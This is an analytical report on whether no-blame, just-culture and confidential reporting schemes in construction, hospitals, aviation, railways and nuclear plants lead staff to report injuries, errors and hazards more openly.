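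Sherratt and Dainty's comparison of death rates does not show that zero policies cause deaths, but it gives no support to the claim that they prevent them. One objection, in a critique published by Neucom, is that Sherratt and Dainty did not know the conditions, practices and culture on any site, and that companies can put a zero policy into practice well or badly. Deaths are also rare even in construction, so a few more or fewer over four years could change the comparison. Contractors with zero policies may also take on more dangerous projects.

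Supporters of zero policies would say that zero is more than a target. Zwetsloot, Leka and Kines (2017), in *Vision Zero*, define the idea as the assumption that all accidents, harm and work-related diseases are preventable, and describe putting it into practice as a process rather than a target. A company that holds this belief could welcome every report as a way to prevent the next accident. But the belief also implies that somebody failed to prevent each accident, and the injured worker may expect to be blamed. Sherratt (2014), in *Exploring 'Zero Target' safety programmes in the UK construction industry*, suggests that the goal may inspire some people while others become detached because they think it unattainable. Those who become detached may still learn that managers do not want to hear about injuries.

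### What US rules allow

The US safety regulator, OSHA, uses employers' injury records to choose which workplaces to inspect, so it has a direct interest in whether incentives suppress reports. In March 2012 it warned in a memorandum that some rewards for having few or no injuries might break its rules on retaliation and record-keeping. Bracewell's *Employer Safety Incentive Programs Might be Unlawful*, a law firm's note on the memorandum, reports that OSHA also objected to some discipline for late reporting. Someone whose sore back gets worse after a few days may have to choose between risking discipline for a late report and saying nothing. Network Rail had a similar problem, because some staff heard that the company would not record an injury they reported more than 24 hours after it happened.

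OSHA's policy was not consistent. One of its voluntary programmes, which exempts employers with exemplary safety systems from routine inspections, banned rewards for low injury rates, but GAO found that the guidance for its other voluntary programmes did not mention such rewards. In 2016 OSHA added a ban on retaliating against workers who report injuries to its record-keeping regulations, and warned that withholding a bonus because of a report could violate the ban. In October 2018 it clarified in another memorandum that employers could still reward low injury rates as long as their schemes did not discourage reporting. Employers could show this by also rewarding people who identified hazards, training staff in their right to report, or checking how willing staff were to report injuries. OSHA can withdraw a memorandum more easily than it can change a regulation.

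### Paying for reports instead

If the employer in the crew example instead paid the $2,000 for finding a hazard and helping to fix it, the sprained wrist wouldn't cost anyone a bonus, and reporting the broken step that caused it might earn one. OSHA has long preferred such schemes. Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012) lists some of OSHA's suggestions, including T-shirts for safety committee members, modest rewards for ideas and a party when everyone has completed safety training. One of the carpentry apprentices worked on a site with monthly prizes for reporting and correcting hazards.

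Rewards for reporting create a different problem, as quotas for observation cards did on the British construction site. Network Rail's league table gave a point for each hazard removed, and one unit that found several hypodermic needles in one place reportedly counted each needle separately. Rewarding quality makes it harder to inflate a score this way. The 2008/09 table deducted 50 points for a lost-time injury but awarded up to 80 for a good accident investigation, so a unit could gain 30 points by reporting an injury and investigating it well. But somebody had to judge the quality of the investigation, and losing a certificate could far outweigh the points gained.

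After the under-reporting came to light, Network Rail cut the table to ten measures, all rewarding safety work. Staff and contractors still made only about 1,200 near-miss or close-call reports in 2011, according to RailStaff's *…a handful of rules together with the right Safety Culture*. Network Rail's Gareth Llewellyn compared this with around 35,000 a year at Shell. The comparison is rough because the two companies differ in size and work. But people who had seen colleagues lose overtime for reporting an injury may well have wanted more than a new points system before reporting anything themselves.

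## Have no-blame programmes made hospital staff more open?

At Network Rail, people kept quiet about injuries mainly because they feared for their jobs and contracts. Hospitals have spent more than two decades trying to remove that fear. Reformers first called for a "blame-free" culture, in which staff could report errors without being punished. Many hospitals later adopted the stricter "just culture". Senior managers, accreditors and governments promoted these programmes, so hospitals offer some of the best evidence on attempts to impose openness from above.

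A no-blame programme can have three separate results. Staff may report more events, they may report more of what is hard to admit, such as serious harm or their own mistakes, and patients may be safer. Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 reports one year and 1,300 the next. If the extra 300 are all about falls and missing notes, staff may still be hiding their drug errors. If nobody acts on the reports, patients are no safer than before.

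### Most US hospitals adopted just culture, but staff still expected blame

*An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety* (Edwards, 2018) combined three sources on US hospitals: a survey about peer review (in which clinicians examine their colleagues' cases), published quality ratings, and a national survey of hospital staff. Physician's Weekly (2018) reported that 211 (78%) of the 270 hospitals that answered the peer review survey had adopted just culture. More than half thought it had done some good, and 27% saw no effect, according to HealthExec's *‘Just Culture’ has failed to eliminate ‘culture of blame’ in hospitals*.

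The staff survey was less encouraging. Only 45% of staff said their hospital responded to errors without punishing people, and just over half felt it held their mistakes against them. Managers' ratings were about 20% higher than other staff's.

Accounts of the trend differ slightly. The US health department's summary of Edwards's article reports no improvement in how hospitals respond to error, whereas Physician's Weekly describes a modest improvement since 2007. *Just culture* (2019), an article for nurse managers, describes the results as consistent since the first survey in 2004. Even a modest improvement would be disappointing. If 78% of all hospitals had adopted just culture during that period and it had raised each one's score by ten points, the national average should have risen by about eight.

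One possible explanation is that hospitals often changed very little when they adopted just culture. Edwards followed up with some of the hospitals and found that some ran it as a separate programme, while others treated it as a set of principles for nurses only. Union leaders at one hospital expected it to lead to more disciplinary action. They had some reason to, because just culture usually comes with a procedure for separating blameless mistakes from punishable ones, which managers can use to justify punishment. Edwards did not measure these differences. A minority of hospitals may have adopted just culture thoroughly and improved without much effect on the average.

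Edwards also asked how hospitals found the cases they sent to peer review, which is a more direct measure of candour than an attitude score. Clinicians' own reports were among the top three sources in only 25 hospitals, or 9%, and hospitals that had adopted just culture were no more likely to be among them. Edwards wrote that in such a hostile environment "self-reporting would be career suicide". His data do not fully support that claim. Peer review judges individuals, so people have a particular reason not to volunteer a case for it, and some may have reported the same mistakes through the ordinary incident system.

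Hospitals also cannot promise staff that nobody outside the hospital will punish them. Paradiso (2022), in *Rebuilding trust in just culture*, argues that nurses lost faith in just culture after a court convicted the American nurse RaDonda Vaught of criminally negligent homicide, although many already feared individual blame.

### Can hospitals raise the number of reports?

Edwards did not run an experiment, and hardly anyone else has. Parmelli, Flodgren and colleagues (2012) looked for studies of attempts to get staff to report more in *Interventions to increase clinical incident reporting in health care*, a review for Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence. They would have accepted randomised trials but found none. Of the four studies they included, one compared places with and without the intervention, before and after, and three tracked reporting over time.

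Cochrane's *Are interventions to improve clinical incidence reporting effective?* covers four studies. Reporting rose significantly in the only one with a comparison group. It also rose in one of the other three, though only from nine months onwards, and the remaining two found no significant improvement. Parmelli and colleagues thought the studies too weak to support any conclusion for practice. In both studies where reporting rose, the hospitals had introduced a new reporting system, and an easier form can increase the number of reports without making staff less afraid to report. Controlled comparisons are just as scarce in research on medication-error reporting.

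In England, the National Patient Safety Agency began collecting incident reports from acute hospitals in November 2003, and by March 2009 it had received almost 3.3 million from NHS organisations there. In the first three months of 2009, 94% of those organisations sent at least one report, according to the agency's *Quarterly Data Summary* (2009). The other 22 sent none, and it is hard to believe that all of them had a quarter without incidents.

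Hutchinson, Young and colleagues (2009), in *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data*, examined reports from every acute hospital in England. Reporting rates rose steadily in the 18 months after each hospital joined the reporting system. Hospitals with higher rates also had better staff survey results on safety culture and incident reporting, and better risk-management ratings from the body that handled negligence claims against the NHS. This fits Edmondson's finding from eight nursing units, but both are only correlations.

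The steady rise in reports makes it hard to judge a programme by its report count. Staff probably report more as they get used to a system, so a hospital that launched a no-blame campaign in the same year could easily credit the campaign with the increase.

### Were the extra reports about anything difficult to admit?

One piece of evidence comes from Hutchinson and colleagues, who found that slips, trips and falls made up a smaller share of reports in hospitals that reported more incidents. For example, if one hospital files 100 reports, 40 of them about falls, and another of the same size files 150, 45 of them about falls, the second has only five more reports of falls but 45 more of other incidents.

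That is mildly encouraging, because staff can report a patient's fall without admitting much fault, whereas some of the other reports will concern wrong doses or missed diagnoses. But "everything else" also includes broken equipment and lost paperwork. A better test would count the reports made by the person responsible for the mistake and the reports of severe harm, then compare both counts with patients' records.

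A report can also understate what happened. The Public Service Ombudsman's *Ombudsman launches investigation into duty of candour* (2026) describes how an NHS trust (an organisation that runs hospitals or other health services) classed an incident as "low harm" although someone could have died. The trust therefore did not have to tell the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health care in England, and did so only after the Ombudsman stepped in. Someone at the trust had evidently recorded the incident, so the trust would have looked open in a simple count of reports. English hospitals have had a legal duty for more than a decade to be honest with patients and families about significant harm, and the Ombudsman is now investigating why trusts repeatedly fail to meet it.

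### Why doctors may stay silent without fear of blame

For *Beyond Blame*, Waring (2005) interviewed 28 specialist doctors during a two-year study in the UK. The doctors feared blame, but many also thought reporting errors was "pointless" because they regarded errors as an inevitable part of medicine. They also disliked the paperwork and worried that managers and other non-doctors would use the reports to control the quality of medical work, which doctors saw as a matter for their own profession.

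A no-blame policy lowers the blame that a doctor expects from reporting, but it does not add any benefit. Even a small inconvenience, such as ten minutes with a form, is enough to put off a doctor who sees reporting as pointless. Doctors who worry about managers could even find a well-run system less attractive. Careful analysis of reports gives doctors a reason to think that reporting is worthwhile, but it also gives managers more information with which to question clinical decisions.

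Waring's interviews are more than 20 years old and covered only 28 doctors, too few to show how common these views were. But the interviews suggest why training about blame might change nurses' reporting more than doctors'.

*On the Prospects for a Blame Free Medical Culture* (2009) gives another reason. It argues that doctors see an error as a personal failing and blame themselves, so they seldom think about what in the system contributed. This is compatible with Waring's explanation, since a surgeon may regard errors in general as unavoidable and still be ashamed of her own. If she thinks the fault was entirely hers, she may also see nothing for the hospital to learn from it, and her employer's promise not to punish her would not change that.

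Some under-reporting has little to do with mistakes by the reporter. In *Utilization of nurse-sensitive indicators in nursing practice*, an interview study in German and US hospitals, the American staff described a positive just culture where they worked, but a few thought that nurses under-reported assaults on themselves. One said that managers had already tried to persuade nurses to report them. A nurse hit by a patient usually has no error to confess, but she may think that assaults are part of the job or that nothing will happen if she reports one, much as Waring's doctors thought about errors.

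### A guardian in every English trust

In England, the standard contract under which the NHS buys care requires providers to have a Freedom to Speak Up Guardian, whom staff can tell about a concern in confidence when they don't trust the usual routes or have already tried them. Guardians are supposed to make sure that staff who come to them get support, an answer and protection from retaliation.

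Staff brought 7,087 cases to Guardians in 2017/18 and 38,158 in 2024/25, more than five times as many, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report April 2025* (2026). The growth then stopped, at least for now, with 18,113 cases from April to September 2025 compared with 18,163 in the same months of 2024. Some of the earlier growth probably came from the scheme's expansion beyond NHS trusts to private providers and hospices.

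Most of these cases are not incident reports. Only 17% of those in the latest six months involved patient safety or the quality of care. Almost 42% involved inappropriate attitudes or behaviour, and 39% involved the safety or wellbeing of staff (a case can fall under more than one heading). Bullying can make people afraid to report a drug error, so the guardians may indirectly make staff more candid. But their case numbers don't measure how openly staff report clinical mistakes.

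Staff have also become less confident while the number of cases has grown. Guardians received 87% more cases in 2024/25 than in 2021/22, yet the speaking-up score in the 2025 NHS staff survey was the lowest in five years. In that survey, 71% of staff felt safe raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but only about 55% were confident that their organisation would address them. People may be going to guardians because their own managers do not listen, in which case a growing caseload may be a bad sign. Alternatively, staff may have learned that guardians exist, while money and staffing problems made them more negative in general. The figures are consistent with both explanations.

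Of the 5,304 people who gave feedback on the scheme in those six months, 74% said they would speak up again. But there were more than three times as many cases as responses, and people who regretted going to the guardian may have been less likely to respond. In 475 cases (2.6%), there was an indication that someone had suffered for speaking up.

For *Implementation of 'Freedom to Speak Up Guardians' in NHS acute and mental health trusts*, Jones, Maben and colleagues (2022) interviewed 87 guardians by telephone and studied six trusts in detail, with another 116 interviews, some of them with national officials. The role varied so much that they called its title an umbrella term, and they warned that comparisons of guardians' effectiveness would mean little if they ignored this variation. Many guardians did not have enough time to respond properly to concerns, let alone analyse them and help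 the trust learn from them. Some had adapted the national guidance on how to count concerns, which is another reason to be careful with the totals.

Trusts could meet the requirement by appointing a guardian and then giving that person too few hours to do the job, though not all did this. Jones and colleagues found that the role worked best where a trust planned it early with its staff, gave it enough time and money, and kept reviewing it. Their interviewees included workers who had spoken up to a guardian, but the study provides much less evidence about people who had kept quiet. Jones and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have talked mostly to supporters of the scheme, or to people who gave the answers they thought they should.

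The scheme's national office closed on 30 June 2026. A government-commissioned review by Penny Dash had recommended in July 2025 that health care providers take over most of the responsibility. The NHS contract for 2026/27 still requires guardians, as the National Guardian's Office announced in *Freedom to Speak Up Guardian role will remain part of NHS Standard* (2025). According to NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up*, NHS England now collects the data and supports the guardians. Trusts must publish their guardians' contact details themselves, and the Care Quality Commission checks the arrangements during inspections. The national reviews of why particular groups of staff did not speak up have ended.

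Experts told the Health Service Journal (2026) that the change would have a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to speak up. It is too early to test this prediction, and testing it will be hard because the national figures for 2026/27 leave out private providers and general practices, so the totals will not be comparable with earlier ones. The charity Patient Safety Learning worries that some trusts will not publish their guardians' details, because many had not published their plans for responding to incidents even though NHS England required them to.

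### Mersey Care's restorative approach

The most favourable case is Mersey Care, an NHS trust that provides community and mental health services in the Liverpool region and had about 8,000 staff at the time. In 2014 it had a notably high number of disciplinary cases. It first tried to make the disciplinary process faster and better, but the number of cases did not fall, and from 2015 it tried a different approach.

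Kaur, de Boer and colleagues describe the idea behind the change in *Restorative Just Culture*. In the usual kind of just culture, an organisation asks which rule someone broke, how bad the error was and what the consequences should be. In a restorative one, it asks who has been hurt, what they need and whose job it is to provide it. The people hurt include the member of staff who made the mistake, as well as the patient and the family. Staff still have to account for what they did, but they do so by explaining it and helping to put it right.

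Over 18 months, Mersey Care replaced investigations of supposed offenders with conversations between everyone involved. It stopped suspending staff unless there was evidence of a threat, and removed judgemental language from its policies. Staff could volunteer as ambassadors for the new approach. After a serious incident, the trust held a review within 72 hours instead of five working days, and its counsellors met the team. These changes went well beyond messages and training, because staff could see managers giving up a punishment they had often used.

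Disciplinary and suspension cases in the trust's two operational units fell from 66 to 37. Reports of adverse events rose by 7% to 18% a year from 2014 to 2017. Staff requests for counselling averaged 378 a year in 2016 and 2017, up from 283 in the two years before. Kaur and colleagues estimate that the trust saved about £5 million in salaries, legal costs and termination payments. They credit the programme with half of this, a share they chose rather than measured.

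The fall in disciplinary cases shows that managers kept their promise, but not that staff became more candid, because a trust that stops suspending people will have fewer suspensions however staff behave. The evidence on candour is the increase in reports, which is weaker. Kaur and colleagues assume that the real number of incidents stayed about the same, so that the whole increase reflects a more open and trusting culture. There was no control group, and in Hutchinson's data, reporting rates at English hospitals also rose steadily over 18 months, years before Mersey Care tried its new approach. Some of the increase at Mersey Care also seems to have come before that approach was fully in place.

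Before the change, half of the clinical staff said they felt inhibited from speaking out about adverse events, and some had not always told the truth. Kaur and colleagues do not give a matching figure from afterwards, which would have been more informative than the savings. Their interviewees included the chief executive, senior managers and a staff representative, but no front-line staff, although they concede that interviewing them would have been valuable. Two of the paper's authors worked for Mersey Care, but the outside researchers did not help design or run the programme.

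Mersey Care has since helped to develop a four-day accredited course to help other organisations copy its approach, according to NHS England's *Sharing good practice Mersey Care* (2019). That gives the trust an interest in the approach's reputation, but its own account is not wholly positive. A case study from NHS England (2021) acknowledges that the change was incomplete and that some parts of the trust had embraced it more than others. The trust could learn much more by comparing reporting in those parts, and checking a sample of patients' records in each, than it can from the yearly totals.

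### Whether more reports meant safer patients

In one large study, Edwards found no link between just culture and hospitals' published safety ratings beyond what chance would produce. In another, Hutchinson and colleagues found no apparent association between reporting rates and standardised mortality ratios, which compare a hospital's deaths with the number expected for patients like its own.

Mortality ratios would probably miss a real benefit. If a hospital has 1,000 deaths a year, 40 of them preventable, and learning from reports prevents a quarter of those 40, it saves ten lives. But chance alone typically moves the total by about 32 deaths from one year to the next, and differences in how ill patients are would add more variation. To detect the benefit, researchers would have to measure the specific harm that the reports were about, such as overdoses of one drug before and after the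 hospital changed how staff stored it.

Reports help patients only if someone uses them. An essay on the Society of Hospital Medicine's blog argues that hospitals took the wrong lesson from aviation when they adopted incident reporting without question. In American aviation, staff report near misses and unsafe conditions to an independent agency, which looks for trends. Many guardians in English hospitals told Jones and colleagues that they lacked time to analyse the concerns they had already received.

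## Does reporting rise when the law and an outside body protect the reporter?

Most of the hospital programmes asked staff to trust that managers would react differently to mistakes. Danish law and the reporting systems in American aviation and on some American railways instead limit the action anyone can take against a person who reports. The two American systems also send reports to an outside body, which may learn the reporter's identity but keeps it from the employer and the regulator.

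### What an American pilot gains by reporting

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from a pilots' association, traces the programme to the investigation of a 1974 airline crash, which found that people in aviation were not sharing safety information. But the FAA can also fine pilots and suspend their certificates. It decided that people would report more freely to another agency, and in August 1975 NASA agreed to collect and analyse the reports. NASA's part of the programme is called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

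Suppose a pilot climbs above her assigned altitude and reports it to NASA on a form with a strip for her name and contact details. NASA first checks whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. It sends crime reports to the Department of Justice and accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board, and both kinds to the FAA, with the names included. For any other report, an analyst may contact her with questions. NASA then date-stamps the strip, returns it to her and keeps no copy. It also deletes anything that might identify her or anyone else she mentions, and NASA (2021) lists companies among the details it removes. It alerts the FAA to urgent hazards after removing the names.

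If a controller reports the climb to the FAA, the agency can still find that she broke the rules. But under its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it will not fine her or suspend her certificate if she meets four conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or evidence that she is unqualified or incompetent to fly. The FAA must not have found her in violation in an enforcement case in the previous five years. And she must prove that she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when she should have known about it, which she can do with the stamped strip.

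ASRS had received more than 1.1 million reports by 2013, so many people use it, but the total doesn't measure what share of events they report. AOPA notes that pilots often file to obtain the waiver, which is worth most when the FAA is likely to find out anyway. If a suspension would cost a pilot $10,000, the waiver is worth $3,000 to her when there is a 30% chance that the FAA will learn of her mistake, but only $10 when the chance is one in a thousand, which hardly covers the time it takes to fill in the form. She may still report because she cares about safety, and she has little to lose since the FAA cannot use her report against her. But the reports probably over-represent mistakes that other people saw.

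One mistake can also produce several reports. Some pilots tried to file for both themselves and their first officer, but only the person named on the strip can get the waiver (Gilbert, 2007, *NASA clarifies its aviation safety reporting system*). NASA also wanted separate reports because they give a fuller picture of the event.

The exclusions limit how far ASRS can shield wrongdoing, but it can still shield some. If a captain deliberately breaks a safety rule without committing a crime or causing an accident, and reports it to NASA, he gets no waiver, but NASA still deletes his name. The FAA probably loses little in that case, because he was unlikely to confess to the FAA instead. It loses more if his first officer reports him to NASA and tells nobody else, because NASA would delete the captain's name from that report too, and he could keep flying.

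### Why reports halved in Denmark before the law changed

In 1997 Denmark's freedom of information law forced the country's aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports. The airlines and other operators complained, and by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to Denmark's Civil Aviation Administration (2007). The authority began talks with the transport ministry that year, and in 2001 parliament changed the law.

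SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, which draws on an article by the head of incident investigation at the Danish air traffic control company Naviair, describes the country's new reporting system as compulsory, strictly non-punitive and strictly confidential. Air traffic controllers and pilots who report are immune from penalties, and revealing what they reported is an offence. Aviation employers, like hospitals, cannot promise protection from the courts. *Procedural justice for all*, an article on European aviation, gives the example of an aircraft maintenance engineer who fought an eight-year legal battle against being held accountable for his work.

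The fall in reporting before the law changed is better evidence about confidentiality than any rise afterward, because in 2001 Denmark made reporting safer and compulsory at the same time. A controller who had never been afraid to report might start because the law now required it. A compulsory system also has to specify what people must report, and if its list includes minor events that nobody used to report, the total will rise even if people are no more candid than before. To separate these effects, an investigator could take one kind of event that radar records automatically, such as two aircraft passing too close, and compare the share that controllers reported before and after the change.

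In 1997, by contrast, the main known change was that outsiders could read the reports. Flying is unlikely to have become twice as safe in two years, so most of the fall was probably due to people not reporting incidents. But the comparison covers only two years, and companies may have withheld reports as much as their employees did, since a published report can embarrass an airline even if it names nobody.

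The new system produced information that people used. Air traffic reports made up about 24% of the total and flight safety reports 69%, according to a paper published by ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency. Many reports described situations in which an aircraft or vehicle could have strayed onto a runway, and the authority and the companies concerned took action.

### A confidential channel for railway workers

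American railways were a harder place to try this. Under a 1908 law, an injured railway worker can win compensation only by proving that the railway was negligent, and the amount depends on how the blame is divided between them. Workers and managers therefore each have a financial reason to blame the other.

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety, copied much of the aviation system in its Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS). *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) covers the first four sites, which started between 2007 and 2011. Two were parts of freight railways, Union Pacific's North Platte area and Canadian Pacific's Chicago area. The others were the passenger railways New Jersey Transit and Amtrak. About 350 staff could report at the smallest site and 2,500 at the largest.

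A worker sends a report to an outside agency (at first the federal Bureau of Transportation Statistics, now NASA), which interviews the worker and removes identifying details. The report then goes to the railway, where a peer review team of managers, union members and an FRA inspector works out the causes and recommends changes. Unlike in ASRS, the people who can fix a problem at a particular yard get to read about it.

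The railways could not offer protection on their own, because federal rules require a railway to take away a train driver's certificate after certain violations. The FRA had to grant waivers before a railway could let someone off, and it also agreed not to fine the railways for what the reports revealed. If the railway needs to know about an event immediately, the worker must tell managers as well as file a report. The usual example is a run-through switch, where a train damages a switch by forcing its way through when it is set for another track.

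### What changed at the four sites

Because the railways asked for confidentiality, Ranney and colleagues refer to them only by number:

| Site | Monthly reports per 100 eligible staff | Staff willing to report, start and end | Change in derailments | After the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.37, later 0.87 | about 50%, 83% | 41% lower; no significant change at a comparison site | Left |
| 2 | 0.75, later 0.45 | about 50%, 83% | 30% lower in months of high use | Stayed |
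| 3 | 0.57, later 0.80 | no figures | 20% lower, not statistically significant | Stayed |
| 4 | 3.10 throughout | 82%, 62% | 32% lower; 40% lower in a comparison area | Left |

At Sites 1 and 2, many more people said they were willing to report, yet the number of reports fell by more than a third. Ranney and colleagues suggest that another large safety programme may have distracted staff at Site 1, and that personnel changes at the outside agency may have made staff at Site 2 hesitate. Fewer close calls could also explain part of the fall. C3RS seems to have worked at three sites, including these two, where the report count alone would have suggested it was failing.

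The content of the reports is better evidence of candour. At the three sites with figures, 910 of 1,630 reports (56%) concerned events that the reporter had not disclosed to managers, such as speeding and near-collisions. Speeding was the most common subject across the four sites. A crew that reports its own speeding is admitting to a violation, which is harder than reporting a patient's fall or a colleague's missing gloves.

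Protecting crews who report run-through switches can directly prevent accidents. Staff at Site 2 said that crews used to try to repair damaged switches without telling anyone, and when a repair failed, the next train could derail. Once crews could tell managers without being disciplined, managers had the switches repaired properly. At Site 1, incidents recorded in the railway's own database rose from 0.3 to 2.8 a month in the category that mostly covers run-through switches. Derailments caused by human error fell over much the same period, so at least part of the rise probably came from more reporting. Staff there thought that C3RS had improved the tracking of damaged switches.

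The derailment figures are uncertain. Site 1 has the strongest evidence, because a similar location at the same railway without C3RS showed no improvement. But Site 1 started with more than twice that location's derailment rate, so it had more room to improve, and the other safety programme may have helped. Site 2's result depends on treating any month with at least one reported run-through switch as a month of high use. The evaluators also chose what to measure at each site partly by asking participants what had improved, which makes favourable results more likely.

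They also tested the fear that immunity would make people careless. None of the derailment figures supports that fear, and injuries to train crews at Site 2 were 18% lower in periods when C3RS was active. At Site 3, disciplinary hearings for breaking operating rules fell by 39%, but part of that drop, like the fall in suspensions at Mersey Care, comes from the promise not to discipline people who report.

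### Most reports, least trust

Site 4 had the same basic protection as the other sites and received more than twice as many reports per employee as any of them. But many of the reports contained too little detail for the peer review team to work out what had gone wrong. Some workers treated C3RS as a way to "get out of jail free" and wrote just enough to qualify.

Management had introduced a harsher discipline system at the same time. Managers and unions then argued about which events C3RS covered, and several workers who had reported were disciplined anyway. One lost six months' work over an offence connected with his report. Ranney and colleagues think these disputes made people report even less. Union members of the peer review team did not help carry out its recommendations, and few changes followed. Among staff unwilling to report at the end, 55% said it was too much bother, 29% feared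 punishment and 23% thought nothing would change.

Managers wanted each crew member to file a report in return for protection, as in aviation, because otherwise one person's brief account could protect the whole crew. National union officials were concerned about making this compulsory. The two sides could not agree, and the site left C3RS.

A safety climate survey would not have revealed the problem. Staff at Site 4 rated their supervisors' fairness at 3.2 out of 5 at the end, up from 2.7, although far fewer were now willing to report.

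The comparison suggests that protection from discipline can lead people to report even where they distrust management, but that their reports will contain little that is useful unless they also trust the people who will read them. It does not entirely separate protection from trust, because Site 4 broke the protection and damaged trust when it disciplined people who had reported. Ranney and colleagues also counted staff's belief that C3RS was worthwhile as one sign that a site had implemented it well, so their finding that sites with better implementation got better results is partly circular.

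Employers need protection too. Site 1 thought its trial had succeeded but left because managers and unions worried about confidentiality, and the railway feared the public could identify it in a planned national database. It later investigated the causes of incidents through an internal programme without the federal waivers. Nobody has published a comparison of how much its staff reported under the two systems.

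### The large freight railways hold back

After a Norfolk Southern train derailed in Ohio in early 2023 and released toxic gases, the US transport secretary called on the seven largest freight railways to join C3RS. All seven promised to (FreightWaves, *Class I railroads pledge to sign on to federal close call reporting*). The Federal Railroad Administration later announced that Norfolk Southern had agreed to a trial for members of two unions in Atlanta, Elkhart and Roanoke. Two and a half years after the derailment, CBS News found that none of the seven had fully joined. Norfolk Southern and BNSF were running partial trials, and a federal working group that was supposed to negotiate the terms had disbanded. In February 2026 the union safety director Jared Cassity was still urging the railways to join C3RS, which he compared with the aviation system (Cassity, 2026, *Class I railroads must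 join confidential close call reporting system*).

The railways complained that C3RS was cumbersome and no better than their own procedures, but unions told Fortune (2024) that workers avoided the companies' own safety hotlines because they feared retribution. The railways also wanted to discipline repeat offenders. Their trade association said that an aviation system allowed this if someone reported the same violation twice in five years. If it meant ASRS, this was inaccurate. A pilot loses the waiver if the FAA has found her in violation in an enforcement case during the previous five years, not because she has reported before. Under the rule the association described, each honest report would make it riskier to report the same violation again.

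The railways' concern is still reasonable. Someone who repeatedly runs through switches may need retraining or a different job, and a promise of immunity could delay that. But if he stops reporting, the railway may not find out that he is doing it.

### Who can fix what the reports reveal

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes a trial at three terminals of one large, unnamed railway. Each terminal had its own peer review team. Team members said that workers doubted the promises of confidentiality and protection, and that reports often lacked the detail needed for a proper analysis. The number of reports varied between terminals.

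The trial was originally due to last 12 months, and the railway had dropped earlier safety initiatives after a year, so workers had reason to expect this one to end too. The evaluators collected their information in the first nine months from team members, safety managers and FRA inspectors, not from ordinary train crews, so the evidence of distrust is second-hand. Some workers may also not have reported because they didn't know about the scheme. The railway had introduced it over two days in the rooms where crews report for work, and anyone who was away or joined later missed the introduction. At Site 3 in the earlier study, the reporting rate did not rise until the second year. The railway has since extended the trial to about 18 months.

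Removing identifying details makes reports harder to review. At Sites 2 and 3, review teams wanted details that the outside agency had cut to protect the reporter. A team may need the location, train number and time to find a badly placed sign, but any manager with a staff rota could use them to identify the driver. The teams in the 2026 trial could often work out the missing details because they knew their terminals well.

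Relying on local knowledge could keep fixes local. One team discovered that its terminal was using outdated terminology and corrected it. When the evaluators asked, the team said other terminals probably had the same problem, but it had not recommended a wider change. The evaluators could not tell whether the team lacked the authority to do so or did not know enough about the rest of the railway. GAO's *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022) had already called for C3RS to share more effectively what it learned. NASA can warn other railways about a hazard, but it cannot order them to fix it.

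## What happens when a regulator orders a company to repair its culture?

The large American freight railways could delay joining a reporting scheme that the government recommended, but the owner of a nuclear plant has less choice when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concludes that the plant's staff are afraid to raise safety problems. The NRC stepped in at the Millstone plant in Connecticut in 1996 and at Watts Bar in Tennessee in 2016. Other federal bodies have pressed for a better culture at a nuclear waste plant in Washington State and at the aircraft manufacturer Boeing. These are hard cases for any programme because many staff already believed that speaking up was dangerous or pointless.

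### What the NRC means by a chilled work environment

The NRC expects every nuclear plant to have a "safety conscious work environment". The NRC's *Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns* (2016) defines this as one where employees feel free to raise safety concerns, both with their managers and with the NRC, without fear of retaliation.

A worker usually has several ways to raise a concern. She can report a faulty valve or a bad procedure through the corrective action programme, the plant's ordinary system for recording and fixing problems. If she doesn't trust her managers, she can use the employee concerns programme, which is outside the normal chain of command. She can also go directly to the NRC.

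When the NRC finds that workers are holding back concerns, it may send the owner a public "chilled work environment" letter. Hannah (2016) explains in *A Chilling Effect is Not Cool* that workers may hesitate because they fear retaliation or because nobody dealt properly with earlier concerns. A promise not to punish anyone would help only with the fear of retaliation.

The NRC can send such a letter without finding that the reactor is unsafe. It told Watts Bar's owner that it had found no serious safety violations but doubted the company's commitment to putting safety first. The NRC's policy on safety culture sets an expectation, which is harder to enforce than a rule. But the NRC can punish retaliation, false information and breaches of a plant's operating procedures.

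### Millstone could not restart without an outside overseer

According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017), Millstone's owner, an independent contractor and NRC inspectors all found that safety problems had built up at the plant because workers feared retaliation for reporting them. In a separate review, the NRC blamed the work environment and management failures for the continuing trouble with employees' concerns (NRC, 1996).

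NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996), issued that October, barred Northeast Utilities from restarting any of its Millstone reactors until it produced a plan for resolving employees' safety concerns and protecting the people who raised them. The company also had to hire an independent overseer to check that it carried out the plan (NRC (1998)). Another order, issued two months earlier, had required outside checks on the reactors' design and on how the company corrected defects.

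Members of the overseeing team had to have no previous direct involvement with Millstone, and the NRC had to approve their qualifications. They had to be able to survey employees and audit the company's investigations of discrimination complaints. They also had to send their findings to the company and the NRC at the same time, so the company could not soften bad news before the regulator read it.

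The company proposed Little Harbor Consultants, and the NRC agreed. From May 1997 to January 1999, the consultants, the company and NRC staff held about a dozen public meetings near the plant on its work environment (NRC). Workers could attend and compare the official account with what they saw on their shifts. A state advisory council, NEAC, also followed the recovery and usually met every month.

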